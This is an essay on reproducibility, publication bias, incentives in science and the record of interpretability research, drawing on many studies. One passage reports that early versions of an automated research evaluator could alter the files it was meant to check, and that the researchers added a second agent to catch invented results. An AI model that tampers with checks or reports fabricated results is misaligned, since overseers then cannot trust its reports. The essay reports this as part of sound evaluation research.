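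Those percentages leave out the papers that nobody could check. The 73.5% corresponds to 105 papers, or 17.5% of the original 600. The analyses in most of the remaining papers may be sound, but an outsider can't tell. The rates were higher for political science and economics, for newer papers, and for journals that require authors to share data.

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), a newer study, covers 64 articles published in 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a journal where sharing is more common. The Institute for Replication, to which the authors belong, organised 67 independent teams to attempt the reproductions. The results depended on where a team started.

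| Starting point | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Researchers turn raw data into a final dataset by excluding participants, correcting entries and constructing the variables they will analyse. Simmons and colleagues found a lot of undisclosed flexibility in these steps, which are also the steps authors share least. Final datasets were fully available for 74.6% of the articles, and raw data for 46.3%.

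The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but roughly a quarter of all the articles had at least one problem that could have affected an estimate, its significance or its interpretation. Teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the articles from the final data when the shared files came with clear instructions, compared with 48.3% when the instructions were unclear and 50.0% when there were none. Brodeur and colleagues caution that only a small group of articles had clear instructions, and that the authors who wrote them may have been more careful in general.

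Agreeing on a protocol in advance helps to settle a dispute only if someone compares the protocol with what the researchers did. Fifty of the reports in the same study concerned articles with at least one preregistered study, for which the researchers had publicly recorded a plan beforehand. The published work departed from the plan in 42 of these cases, and in 17 the authors disclosed none of the departures.

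Reproduction rates and replication rates measure different things, even though several of them are near one half. A paper may fail to reproduce because the authors lost a file, even if the effect is real.

### Automated checks of interpretability research

Much of the work in these reproduction projects is running code and comparing numbers, which AI agents can now do. Interpretability is an obvious place to try this, because researchers can rerun the experiments on a computer without recruiting anyone.

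Bai and colleagues compared their automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, with human experts on 30 pieces of interpretability research. The evaluator reads the paper, runs the code, and tests the findings on a new model, new data or a related task. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified and reported 51 more that they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the researchers prevented it from running the code or let it see only the written report.

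The human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each piece of research, and the agent was faster. The results are encouraging, but the three experts were authors of the study, and only one of them assessed each piece. Independent reviewers might have agreed with the agent less often. Early versions of the agent could change the files they were supposed to check, so the researchers restricted its access. They also used a second agent to look for invented results.

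Judging whether an explanation is correct is harder to automate. A natural test is whether an agent can rediscover what human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published circuit analyses, including two of the Mary-and-John task. They gave an agent the components of each circuit, and it ran experiments to work out what each component did. A second AI model then compared the agent's descriptions with the experts'. The agent did fairly well, but the researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

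The experts' answer may be wrong or incomplete. One published analysis described an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published description.

A score for the final answer also doesn't measure how the agent reached it. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent, which made about 14 requests for experiments per component, with a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered at once. The two scored about equally, although only the agent had tried to test its ideas on new kinds of sentence.

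The most serious problem is that the agent could draw on memory instead of its experiments. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, which could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their functions without running any experiment, evidently because it had learned the published result during training. For another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one. To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed scrambled numbers into the results. Performance dropped sharply once these made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory was not the whole explanation. With less scrambling, the scores barely changed, which could mean either that the agent was relying on memory or that the pattern was still detectable.

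An agent that has read a published answer can't provide independent evidence for it. Newer models may be better at designing experiments, but they are also likely to have read more of the literature. Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. In all five tasks they tried, experts' groups of heads did better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups usually scored between the two. The test only checks whether the heads in a group are interchangeable, so a group could pass even if the description of its job is wrong. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

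AI agents reduce the work needed for some checks more than others. They make reproduction and robustness checks easy in every field where researchers share data and code. They also make replication easy in interpretability, where new evidence often means new sentences or another available model, but a psychologist still has to find 545 new participants. Because agents can run dozens of versions of a replication, researchers could report only the most striking one. Ten agents that run on the same model may also all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent teams.

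Checking research is becoming easier, but it also has to keep pace as research becomes easier to produce. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and agents can now produce research as well as check it.

### Which claims deserve replication

Even with agents, researchers must choose what to replicate. A replication is most informative when the claim is uncertain. If the claim is almost certainly true or false, the likely result will change few minds. How much other work or policy depends on the answer also matters, as does the cost of the replication.

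McElreath and Smaldino used their model to study whether replication works and which results scientists should communicate. They found that leaving negative results for new hypotheses unpublished often helps, but that reporting failed replications can help even when the replications have less power than the original studies. This may be because most new ideas are wrong, so a failed first test adds little information, whereas a failed replication concerns a claim that people may already believe. If so, a field with limited time should spend it retesting claims in circulation and publicize the failures. The model is simplified, however, and in practice a negative result may save others from repeating the work.

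The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants specifically for replication. Between 2017 and 2019 it ran three rounds with a total budget of three million euros. It funded 24 projects, of which 22 collected new data and two reanalysed the original data. The average grant was about 125,000 euros, if the whole budget was spent. Applicants had to choose "cornerstone research" to replicate, which the Council, as quoted by Derksen and colleagues, defined as work with "substantial consequences with respect to theory or policy".

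This rule directs money to claims that matter, and it resembles the policy that worked in Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation, where scientists replicated only the findings that attracted interest. The Council also required the new studies to follow the original protocol and excluded those that asked the same question in a different way. Derksen and colleagues, many of whom carried out these replications, concluded that replicators often need to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its protocol. An exact copy makes a failure easier to interpret, but it also repeats any flaw in the original design.

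The Netherlands has continued to fund replication. In December 2025 the programme Open Science NL funded 45 projects from a budget of 35 million euros, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). That budget also covers shared research infrastructure, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier three million.

A disadvantage of a rule based on past consequences is that the replication comes after people have relied on the claim. For an expensive study of human participants, there may be no better option, since nobody can predict which of a thousand findings will matter. But interpretability researchers can often test a claim on new sentences or a second model within days, before other projects rely on it.

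## What happens to negative results

An interpretability researcher who tests a published claim on a second model and fails to replicate it could save others months of work by reporting the result. But researchers never write up many negative results, and journals reject others, so positive results are more likely to be published. This *publication bias* can lead a field to accept a false claim even when every published experiment is reported honestly.

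### How a false claim becomes accepted

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a research community settles on a claim. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments. Every positive result is published, but a negative result is published only with probability ρ₀. Readers update their belief after each published result as if every result had been published. The community accepts the claim and stops testing it once belief rises above an upper threshold, and drops the claim if belief falls below a lower one.

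As with a replication, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1−β)/α, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1−α), where α is the false-positive rate and 1−β is the power. In one of Nissen and colleagues' examples, the false-positive rate is 20% and power is 60%, so a published positive result triples the odds and a published negative result halves them.

Suppose bakers are testing whether stirring dough clockwise makes taller loaves, which it doesn't. They start by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true, and will accept it if that rises above 95% or drop it if it falls below 5%.

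| Test | Result | Belief if bakers publish everything | Belief if they publish only positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | Negative | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | Positive | 43% | 75% |
| 4 | Negative | 27% | 75% |
| 5 | Negative | 16% | 75% |
| 6 | Negative | 9% | 75% |
| 7 | Negative | 4% (dropped) | 75% |
| 8 | Positive | – | 90% |
| 9 to 13 | Five negatives | – | 90% |
| 14 | Positive | – | 96% (accepted) |

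The bakers give up after seven tests when they can see the full record, but when the negatives go unpublished they run fourteen tests and reach the wrong answer. Three positives in fourteen tests is about what a 20% false-positive rate would produce. Publishing one of the eleven negatives would only have delayed the mistake. Their belief would have stood at 93% after the fourteenth test, and the next positive would have raised it above 95%.

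Readers could correct for unpublished negative results if they knew what share of negatives was published. If the share were a tenth, for example, they should multiply the odds that a claim is true by just 1.3 for each published positive and divide them by about 4.6 for each published negative. But readers seldom know the share, so Nissen and colleagues assume that they make no correction.

It follows from the model that belief in a false claim rises on average whenever

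α × ln((1−β)/α) > ρ₀ × (1−α) × ln((1−α)/β)

The left side is the chance of a false positive times how much it raises belief on a logarithmic scale. The right side is the chance of a published negative times how much it lowers belief on the same scale. At the bakers' error rates, the two sides balance when about 40% of negatives are published. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, they balance at 9%. To be safe, a community needs to publish somewhat more than the balancing share, because a few false positives can still push belief in a false claim above the threshold.

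Demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem. When most published results favour a false claim, a stricter threshold only makes the community read more of them before deciding. Nissen and colleagues found that stricter standards made a false claim more likely to be accepted when the false-positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published. Undisclosed flexibility in analysis is also harmful. If researchers report a 5% false-positive rate but the real one is 25%, the balance point (the share of negative results that must be published to keep a false claim from gaining support) rises from 9% to 59% at 80% power.

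Negative results may become easier to publish as a claim becomes established, because they are then more surprising. Nissen and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the number of false claims accepted in their model. Something similar seems to have happened in evolutionary ecology. The first papers on whether animals with symmetrical bodies mate more successfully all reported strong associations, and more and more negative findings appeared later.

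Real communities also have protections that the model leaves out. Researchers lose interest in some false claims before accepting them. If false positives can point in either direction, with some bakers finding taller loaves and others shorter ones, anyone who combines the studies will notice the inconsistency. An accepted falsehood may also later conflict with other facts, which gives researchers a reason to test it again.

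### How many negative results are missing

Unpublished studies are hard to count. Drug trials provide the best direct evidence, because regulators know about trials that never reach a journal. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative, and another 5 were presented as positive. The share of negative trials published as negative, one in eight, is above the balance point for accurate tests but far below the one for the bakers' tests.

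In most fields there is no such register, so researchers have to work from the published results. For 200 papers, the SCORE project recorded every claim, significant or not. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* estimates that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims, or 89.6%, were significant. That share is suspiciously high. If social scientists tested equal numbers of true and false hypotheses with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, only 42.5% of their tests would be significant. To reach 89.6% in print, they would have to publish every significant result but only about 9% of the others. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the tests would be significant.

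The SCORE figure can't show where the negatives went. Researchers may have left whole studies unpublished, omitted failed tests from the papers they did publish, or tried other analyses until one gave a positive result. In principle, there could also be an innocent explanation if researchers test ideas that are likely to be true and use very large samples. That is hard to believe for psychology, where studies are known for low statistical power, as Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*.

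A *registered report* prevents a journal from rejecting a study because of its results. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and in a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

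Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both could explain much of the gap. But researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format. They may choose a registered report for a claim they doubt, such as a surprising finding they want to replicate, and doubtful claims fail more often under any format. The 52-point difference therefore doesn't estimate how many negative results are missing from ordinary journals. Still, the topics would have to differ enormously to account for the whole gap, and that wouldn't explain how ordinary articles reach 96% positive results with low statistical power.

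Medicine introduced a related reform, trial registration, which requires researchers to publicly declare the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

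Unpublished studies can't explain this drop, since the institute's large trials are nearly always published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to choose the best-looking outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related measure other than the main one improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, almost half of the 25 trials could have looked successful.

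None of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the change in results. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. The use of placebos hardly changed (60% of trials before, 64% after), and nearly all the later trials had industry support, which should have favoured positive results. They could not rule out that routine care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. They say their data can't establish a cause.

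The outcomes measured also changed, but this explains only part of the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than the death rate, and few of the later trials used such measures. But in a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, success also declined among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other medical events. Of these, 7 of 14 early trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

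Leading journals do publish negative results where trials are large and registration is routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four prominent medical journals, and 25 of the trials had a non-significant main result.

### What makes a negative result informative

Many unpublished negative results deserve little attention because they don't show why the experiment failed. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect from a language model's internal activity whether the model is lying, and the probe does no better than guessing. The information may not be there, or she may have used too few examples, looked at the wrong layer or mixed up the labels. At this stage, no one can tell which explanation is right.

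Like a failed replication, a negative result is weak evidence unless the study had high power. The researcher should also report how large an effect the data leave possible. Suppose two bakers each measure a gain of 0.1 cm from clockwise stirring. One baked hundreds of loaves, and her 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 cm. The other baked eight, and his runs from −1.6 to 1.8 cm. Neither result is significant, but only hers rules out a gain of one centimetre. If the bakers had agreed beforehand that any gain under half a centimetre was too small to matter, they could conclude from her result, but not from his, that the trick is useless in practice.

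The probe researcher also needs a positive control. She could use the same layer and the same number of examples to detect something the model almost certainly represents, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If that fails too, she should look for a bug. Google DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders had this kind of control, because an ordinary probe found harmful intent in the same activity.

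She also has to test the original method fairly, which means using the original code and settings where they exist, tuning the method as carefully as its rivals, and asking its developers what she might have missed. The SCORE teams did much of this.

Even a careful test can't refute a claim that is too vague. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a technique for keeping training data private. Its developers called it private without defining the term, so Carlini complained that nobody could write a paper claiming to break it. Interpretability has the same problem when someone says a feature "represents honesty" without specifying what result would count against the claim.

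### Where machine-learning researchers can publish refutations

Machine-learning researchers can publish negative results in several places, most of them minor. Workshops such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and "Insights from Negative Results in NLP" invite work on ideas that were expected to succeed but failed. Laboratories also post research notes, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with its negative results on autoencoders. A note can appear within days and can describe failures that nobody would turn into a full paper. But usually no independent reviewer has checked it, and a well-known laboratory's note will attract far more readers than a student's.

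Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these outlets can't correct the record. The field publishes mainly through conferences, which generally don't have editors, as journals do, who can attach a correction to an accepted paper or force its withdrawal. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, or keep quiet. One researcher discovered that a new training method had looked good only because its developers had badly tuned the method they compared it with. He said the community wouldn't value a paper about this, and he never documented it outside Twitter. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers can learn this only by piecing together scattered comments.

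One proposal is for the main conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and addresses the central claims of an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticises. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce perfectly but don't support the conclusion, as with the supposed song-title neuron in BERT.

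Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their evidence for the proposal is partly anecdotal, and they wrote several of the refutations they cite. The proposal nevertheless appeared in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025.

As of October 2026, NeurIPS has not created the refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. It is instead trying out a narrower official track for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, says that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations, and it welcomes work that tests whether a finding extends to new settings. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each paper, which stays in the journal's proceedings, not the conference's. The claims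 under test must come from papers published since 2025, which excludes most of the interpretability claims that later tests overturned. Researchers will present the first papers in Sydney in December 2026.

### Flooding, weak incentives and easy failures

Some researchers think that publishing every negative result would bury readers. In McElreath and Smaldino's model, leaving negative results on new hypotheses unpublished often helped, which gives this view some support. Nissen and colleagues object that scientists in that model judge a claim only by its tally, the number of published positives minus the number of negatives. If false positives are very rare and real effects often go undetected, three positives and four negatives are strong evidence for a claim, while a single negative is mild evidence against it, yet the tally is −1 in both cases. In Nissen and colleagues' own model, publishing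 more negatives always reduces the number of false claims accepted.

But their model assumes that reading takes no time or effort, and that assumption is the main point in dispute. Researchers can't read everything, so they need a way to find the negative results that matter. A searchable archive would let researchers look up earlier attempts before starting a project, without asking everyone else to read them. Journals and conferences could then reserve space for negative results about widely accepted claims, where Nissen and colleagues found that publishing negatives helped a lot. The significance test in the proposed refutations track would have a similar effect.

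AI agents can now produce more replication reports than any human community could read closely. In July and August 2026, the companies Hugging Face and AlphaXiv ran *Reproducing ICML 2026*, in which volunteers used coding agents to check papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 reports covering 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

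The same exercise shows how easily an attempt to reproduce a claim can fail. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single failed attempt at one of those would have been a poor guide. Missing code, missing data and tests at a reduced scale all caused difficulties. The organisers offered early participants $20 each in computing credit, which is too little to repeat a large training run. When an agent fails to reproduce a claim under those conditions, the paper is worth checking, and a person then has to establish whether the claim or the attempt was at fault.

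Experts also make mistakes when they try to refute a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique of a defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network). The critics first reported that the defence did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose holding refutations to strict review standards and involving the original authors, who have the strongest motive to find such errors. Those authors also have a motive to obstruct a sound critique, so an editor without a stake in the dispute would have to make the decision.

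The hardest objection to answer is that researchers gain little from doing this work. NeurIPS acknowledges that reproducibility studies earn little credit in a field that rewards novelty, and Nissen and colleagues say that a job talk based mainly on negative findings would be very unusual. A conference track offers some recognition, but only after the researcher has spent months on work that reviewers may reject. A registered report reduces that risk, because the journal accepts the article before anyone knows whether the result is negative.

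## How attention and career incentives favour early claims

A researcher who introduces a method that other people adopt gains far more than one who shows that a method fails. Three separate processes can then help early claims spread before there is enough evidence for them. Promises about a new method attract money and people before anyone has tested it. Extreme early results attract attention, and so do the results that contradict them. Methods that produce many publications spread because the people who use them get the jobs, even if nobody cheats.

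### Promises made before the evidence

Funders pay for research before its results exist, so applicants have to describe what they expect to find. Sociologists who study expectations, including Nik Brown and Mike Michael in 2003 and Mads Borup and colleagues in 2006, treat such promises as part of how a technology develops, because promises change what people do. If a laboratory promises that a method will let engineers read a neural network's reasoning, funders may offer grants, students may choose it for their theses, and rival laboratories may hire people to work on it. That support would improve the method's chance of success.

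Extra researchers can improve a tool, but they can't make a false claim about a network true. The claim that BERT's neuron 221 is a neuron for song titles, for example, would have been false however much funding it attracted.

Scientists also seem to be promising more. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite a count showing that the frequency of the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" in biomedical abstracts rose by at least 2,500% between 1974 and 2014, which is unlikely to reflect an equal rise in actual innovation.

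### Early extremes and quick contradictions

The first results on a question are often the most extreme, and contradictions can follow quickly. *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005) calls this the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek god who kept changing shape. The study covered 44 questions about whether a genetic variant is associated with a disease and, for comparison, 37 about medical treatments tested in randomised trials. For each, the researchers added the published studies in date order and recorded when the most and least favourable results appeared.

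At the first point where the genetic studies could be compared, the most favourable result ever published had appeared for 22 questions and the least favourable for 10. At the second point, the least favourable result appeared for 15 questions and the most favourable for 5. The trials showed no such sequence. *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*, an earlier abstract by Ioannidis and Trikalinos on the same data, reported that disagreement between studies peaked at one of the first two points for 31 of 40 genetic questions, compared with 15 of 32 treatment questions.

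The researchers had predicted this pattern, reasoning that controversial data attract both investigators and editors. A strong association is exciting when first reported, and once it is well known, so is a study that finds the opposite. Small early studies would also produce extreme results by chance, but chance alone would not explain why the favourable extreme came first. However, the counts are modest, and real differences between the populations studied could explain some of the disagreement.

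The contrast with trials is also evidence against a standard "hype cycle", an idea popularised by the consulting firm Gartner, in which expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. The genetic studies resemble the rise and collapse, but the trials don't. Trials take longer and test more specific questions, so researchers can't answer one striking result with another within months. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that the pattern varied a great deal between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity.

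People also tend to recognise hype cycles in hindsight, in technologies that recovered, because those that disappeared are easier to forget. A drop in enthusiasm for a method such as sparse autoencoders is therefore no reason to expect a recovery.

### How careless methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a community of 100 laboratories in which every scientist is honest. Each laboratory has a power W and a level of effort e, from 1 to 100, which stands for how rigorously it works. Rigorous work takes time, so the probability that a laboratory starts a new study in a given time step is

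h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Effort also reduces the false-positive rate:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model behind the table, one in ten new hypotheses is true, and laboratories can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. The table shows three laboratories with 80% power that test only new hypotheses for 100 time steps.

| Effort | Studies run | False-positive rate | Papers published | Share of papers that are false |
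|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 runs only about a fifth more studies but publishes two and a half times as many papers, and nearly all the extra papers are false positives.

After each time step, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, much as a successful professor's students start their own groups. The new laboratory copies its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. In the first runs, nobody replicated anything and a new paper earned one unit of credit. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 80% and let effort vary, all the laboratories started at an effort of 75. Over a million time steps, average effort fell to very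 low levels and most published findings were false. Laboratories that happened to be less careful had more successors, so standards fell without any laboratory deciding to lower them.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 units, the credit for 100 new findings. Effort still collapsed. When they required half of all studies to be replications, effort declined more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

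This happens because the selection rule rewards the best of ten laboratories, not the average one. If a careless laboratory has published 14 false findings and each has a 3% chance of being exposed, there is about a 65% chance that none will be. Careless laboratories may earn less credit on average than careful ones because the penalty for exposure is large. But among several careless laboratories, at least one will probably avoid exposure, and it will have the longest list of papers. In a simpler version of the model, replication could give careful laboratories the higher average, but the top performers were still careless.

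*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* found a coding error in this simulation. In the original version, laboratories replicated slightly more often over time, reaching about 8% of their studies. In the corrected version, they replicated frequently for a brief period, but the main conclusion still held.

The result depends on the rewards built into the model. Smaldino and McElreath expect it to hold wherever negative results are harder to publish or less effort increases output. But laboratories in their simulation can't improve the hypotheses they choose to test. *The natural selection of good science* (2021) describes a rival model in which they can choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be true. Having that choice restored high effort, even without replication. This fits the earlier calculation in which prior odds had the largest effect on how many findings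 were true. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argue that open science and partly random funding can also slow the decline.

Evidence that the process operates in real science is indirect. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over the five decades despite repeated and widely cited complaints. One would expect this if low power helped careers. But the reviews don't show why power stayed low, nor do they show a decline like the one in the simulation.

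Interpretability researchers face a similar choice about whether to run their method on an untrained network as a control. The control takes time and may undermine the finding, and a group that skips it can publish sooner. Nobody has shown how much such choices affect careers in the field.

### Citations to findings that failed to replicate

If striking claims attract attention whether or not they are true, unreliable findings may be cited at least as often as reliable ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from three replication projects: one in psychology, one in economics, and one on social science papers published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

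The press release misreported this as "153 times more". A 2024 blog post, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, pointed out the error and objected to labelling a paper "nonreplicable" just because one replication missed a significance threshold.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone. *Revised* (2019), an analysis of 99 papers from that project, found a difference in citations of less than 1%. Its margin of error was wide, so papers that replicated could have had anywhere from a third fewer citations to 50% more than those that did not. In the combined sample, the gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, which supplied only 21 papers.

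Medical research gives little support for a general rule either. In a separate paper from the same year as his essay on false findings, Ioannidis (2005) compared highly cited clinical studies with matched controls and found no significant difference in the share that later research refuted.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though they admit that they can't test this explanation. Experts who bet on the replications in advance predicted fairly well which would succeed, and the papers they doubted had more citations. The same pattern could arise if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper. Surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with, so a larger share of those that pass review will be false, and people will still cite them more because they are surprising. To prevent this, reviewers would have to demand stronger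 evidence for surprising claims.

Failed replications seem to have little effect on how often researchers cite the original findings. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap between findings that failed to replicate and those that replicated, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Two other studies of the psychology project had similar results. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little adjustment in citations after 95 replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

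*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample of 228 failed replications and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. The decline grew with time, so studies that followed citations for only a few years could easily have missed most of it. Their results are compatible with this estimate if psychologists respond to failed replications weakly and slowly.

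Economists don't seem to cite papers less after a failed replication or a critical comment. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, started with 204 replicated studies, 111 of which the replicators considered refuted. They matched the studies with unreplicated papers that had almost the same number of citations in each year before the replication appeared, and found no evidence that a negative replication reduced later citations. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. The comments had no effect on citations to the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems.

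*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* tracked citations of four prominent psychology findings that large, multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science*, other researchers cited the findings at a similar rate afterwards, with slightly fewer favourable citations and slightly more critical ones, and most articles ignored the failed replications. Continuing to cite a paper is not necessarily a mistake, since one failed replication may be weak evidence and people also cite papers for their methods, but these reasons are weaker when the contradiction is strong.

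Medical claims can also continue to have defenders after they are discredited. In 1993, two studies suggested that vitamin E greatly reduced heart disease, but large randomised trials later contradicted them. Tatsioni (2007) examined how the claimed benefit was still defended in other articles.

Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies in which retracted biomedical papers received 65% and 69% fewer citations a year than similar papers. Retractions often involve fraud or gross error, so a failed replication wouldn't have the same effect even with equal publicity. But a retraction notice is attached to the paper, whereas a reader has to search for a replication. This difference supports the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues that conferences should link critiques to the original papers.

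In a larger test now under way, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) use a library of more than 1,000 replications to compare matched controls with studies that failed to replicate.

### Interpretability from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has been one of the most optimistic laboratories in interpretability. In October 2023 it published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on a very small language model, and suggested that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. In May 2024 it published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, showing that researchers could train autoencoders on a large commercial model. The null baseline with random networks and the systematic comparisons with ordinary probes came in 2025, after many researchers had taken up the method.

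In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its own negative results. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to scan a model for problems, within five to ten years.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of investment in mechanistic interpretability had produced almost nothing. Their examples included saliency maps, BERT's neurons, sparse autoencoders and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In that study, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

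Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the goal is achievable, because a modern model's weights fill terabytes and its behaviour is unlikely to fit into an explanation short enough to understand. An explanation that short would have to leave out rare cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. This is a good argument against relying on a simple explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because that can be useful if researchers know when it stops working.

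Hendrycks and Hiscott's account of the record is too negative. They treat saliency maps as a single method that failed the randomisation test, but plain gradient maps passed it. They begin their essay by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but the change concerned sparse autoencoders. They also leave out findings that have held up in several models, such as induction heads. Hendrycks has a stake in the dispute too, because he helped to develop representation engineering, the approach the essay recommends. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Still, they are right that a method's share of attention should depend on its track record, and that standard would apply equally to representation engineering.

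DeepMind's team set out a middle position in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was still working on interpretability but had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose concrete safety problems, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks where it could check the results.

The disagreement continued in 2026, and the review by Lee and colleagues found evidence for both sides. As of October 2026, it is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, whose end date falls between 2030 and 2035. It will be hard to judge even then unless someone specifies which problems the scan should detect and how often it may miss them.

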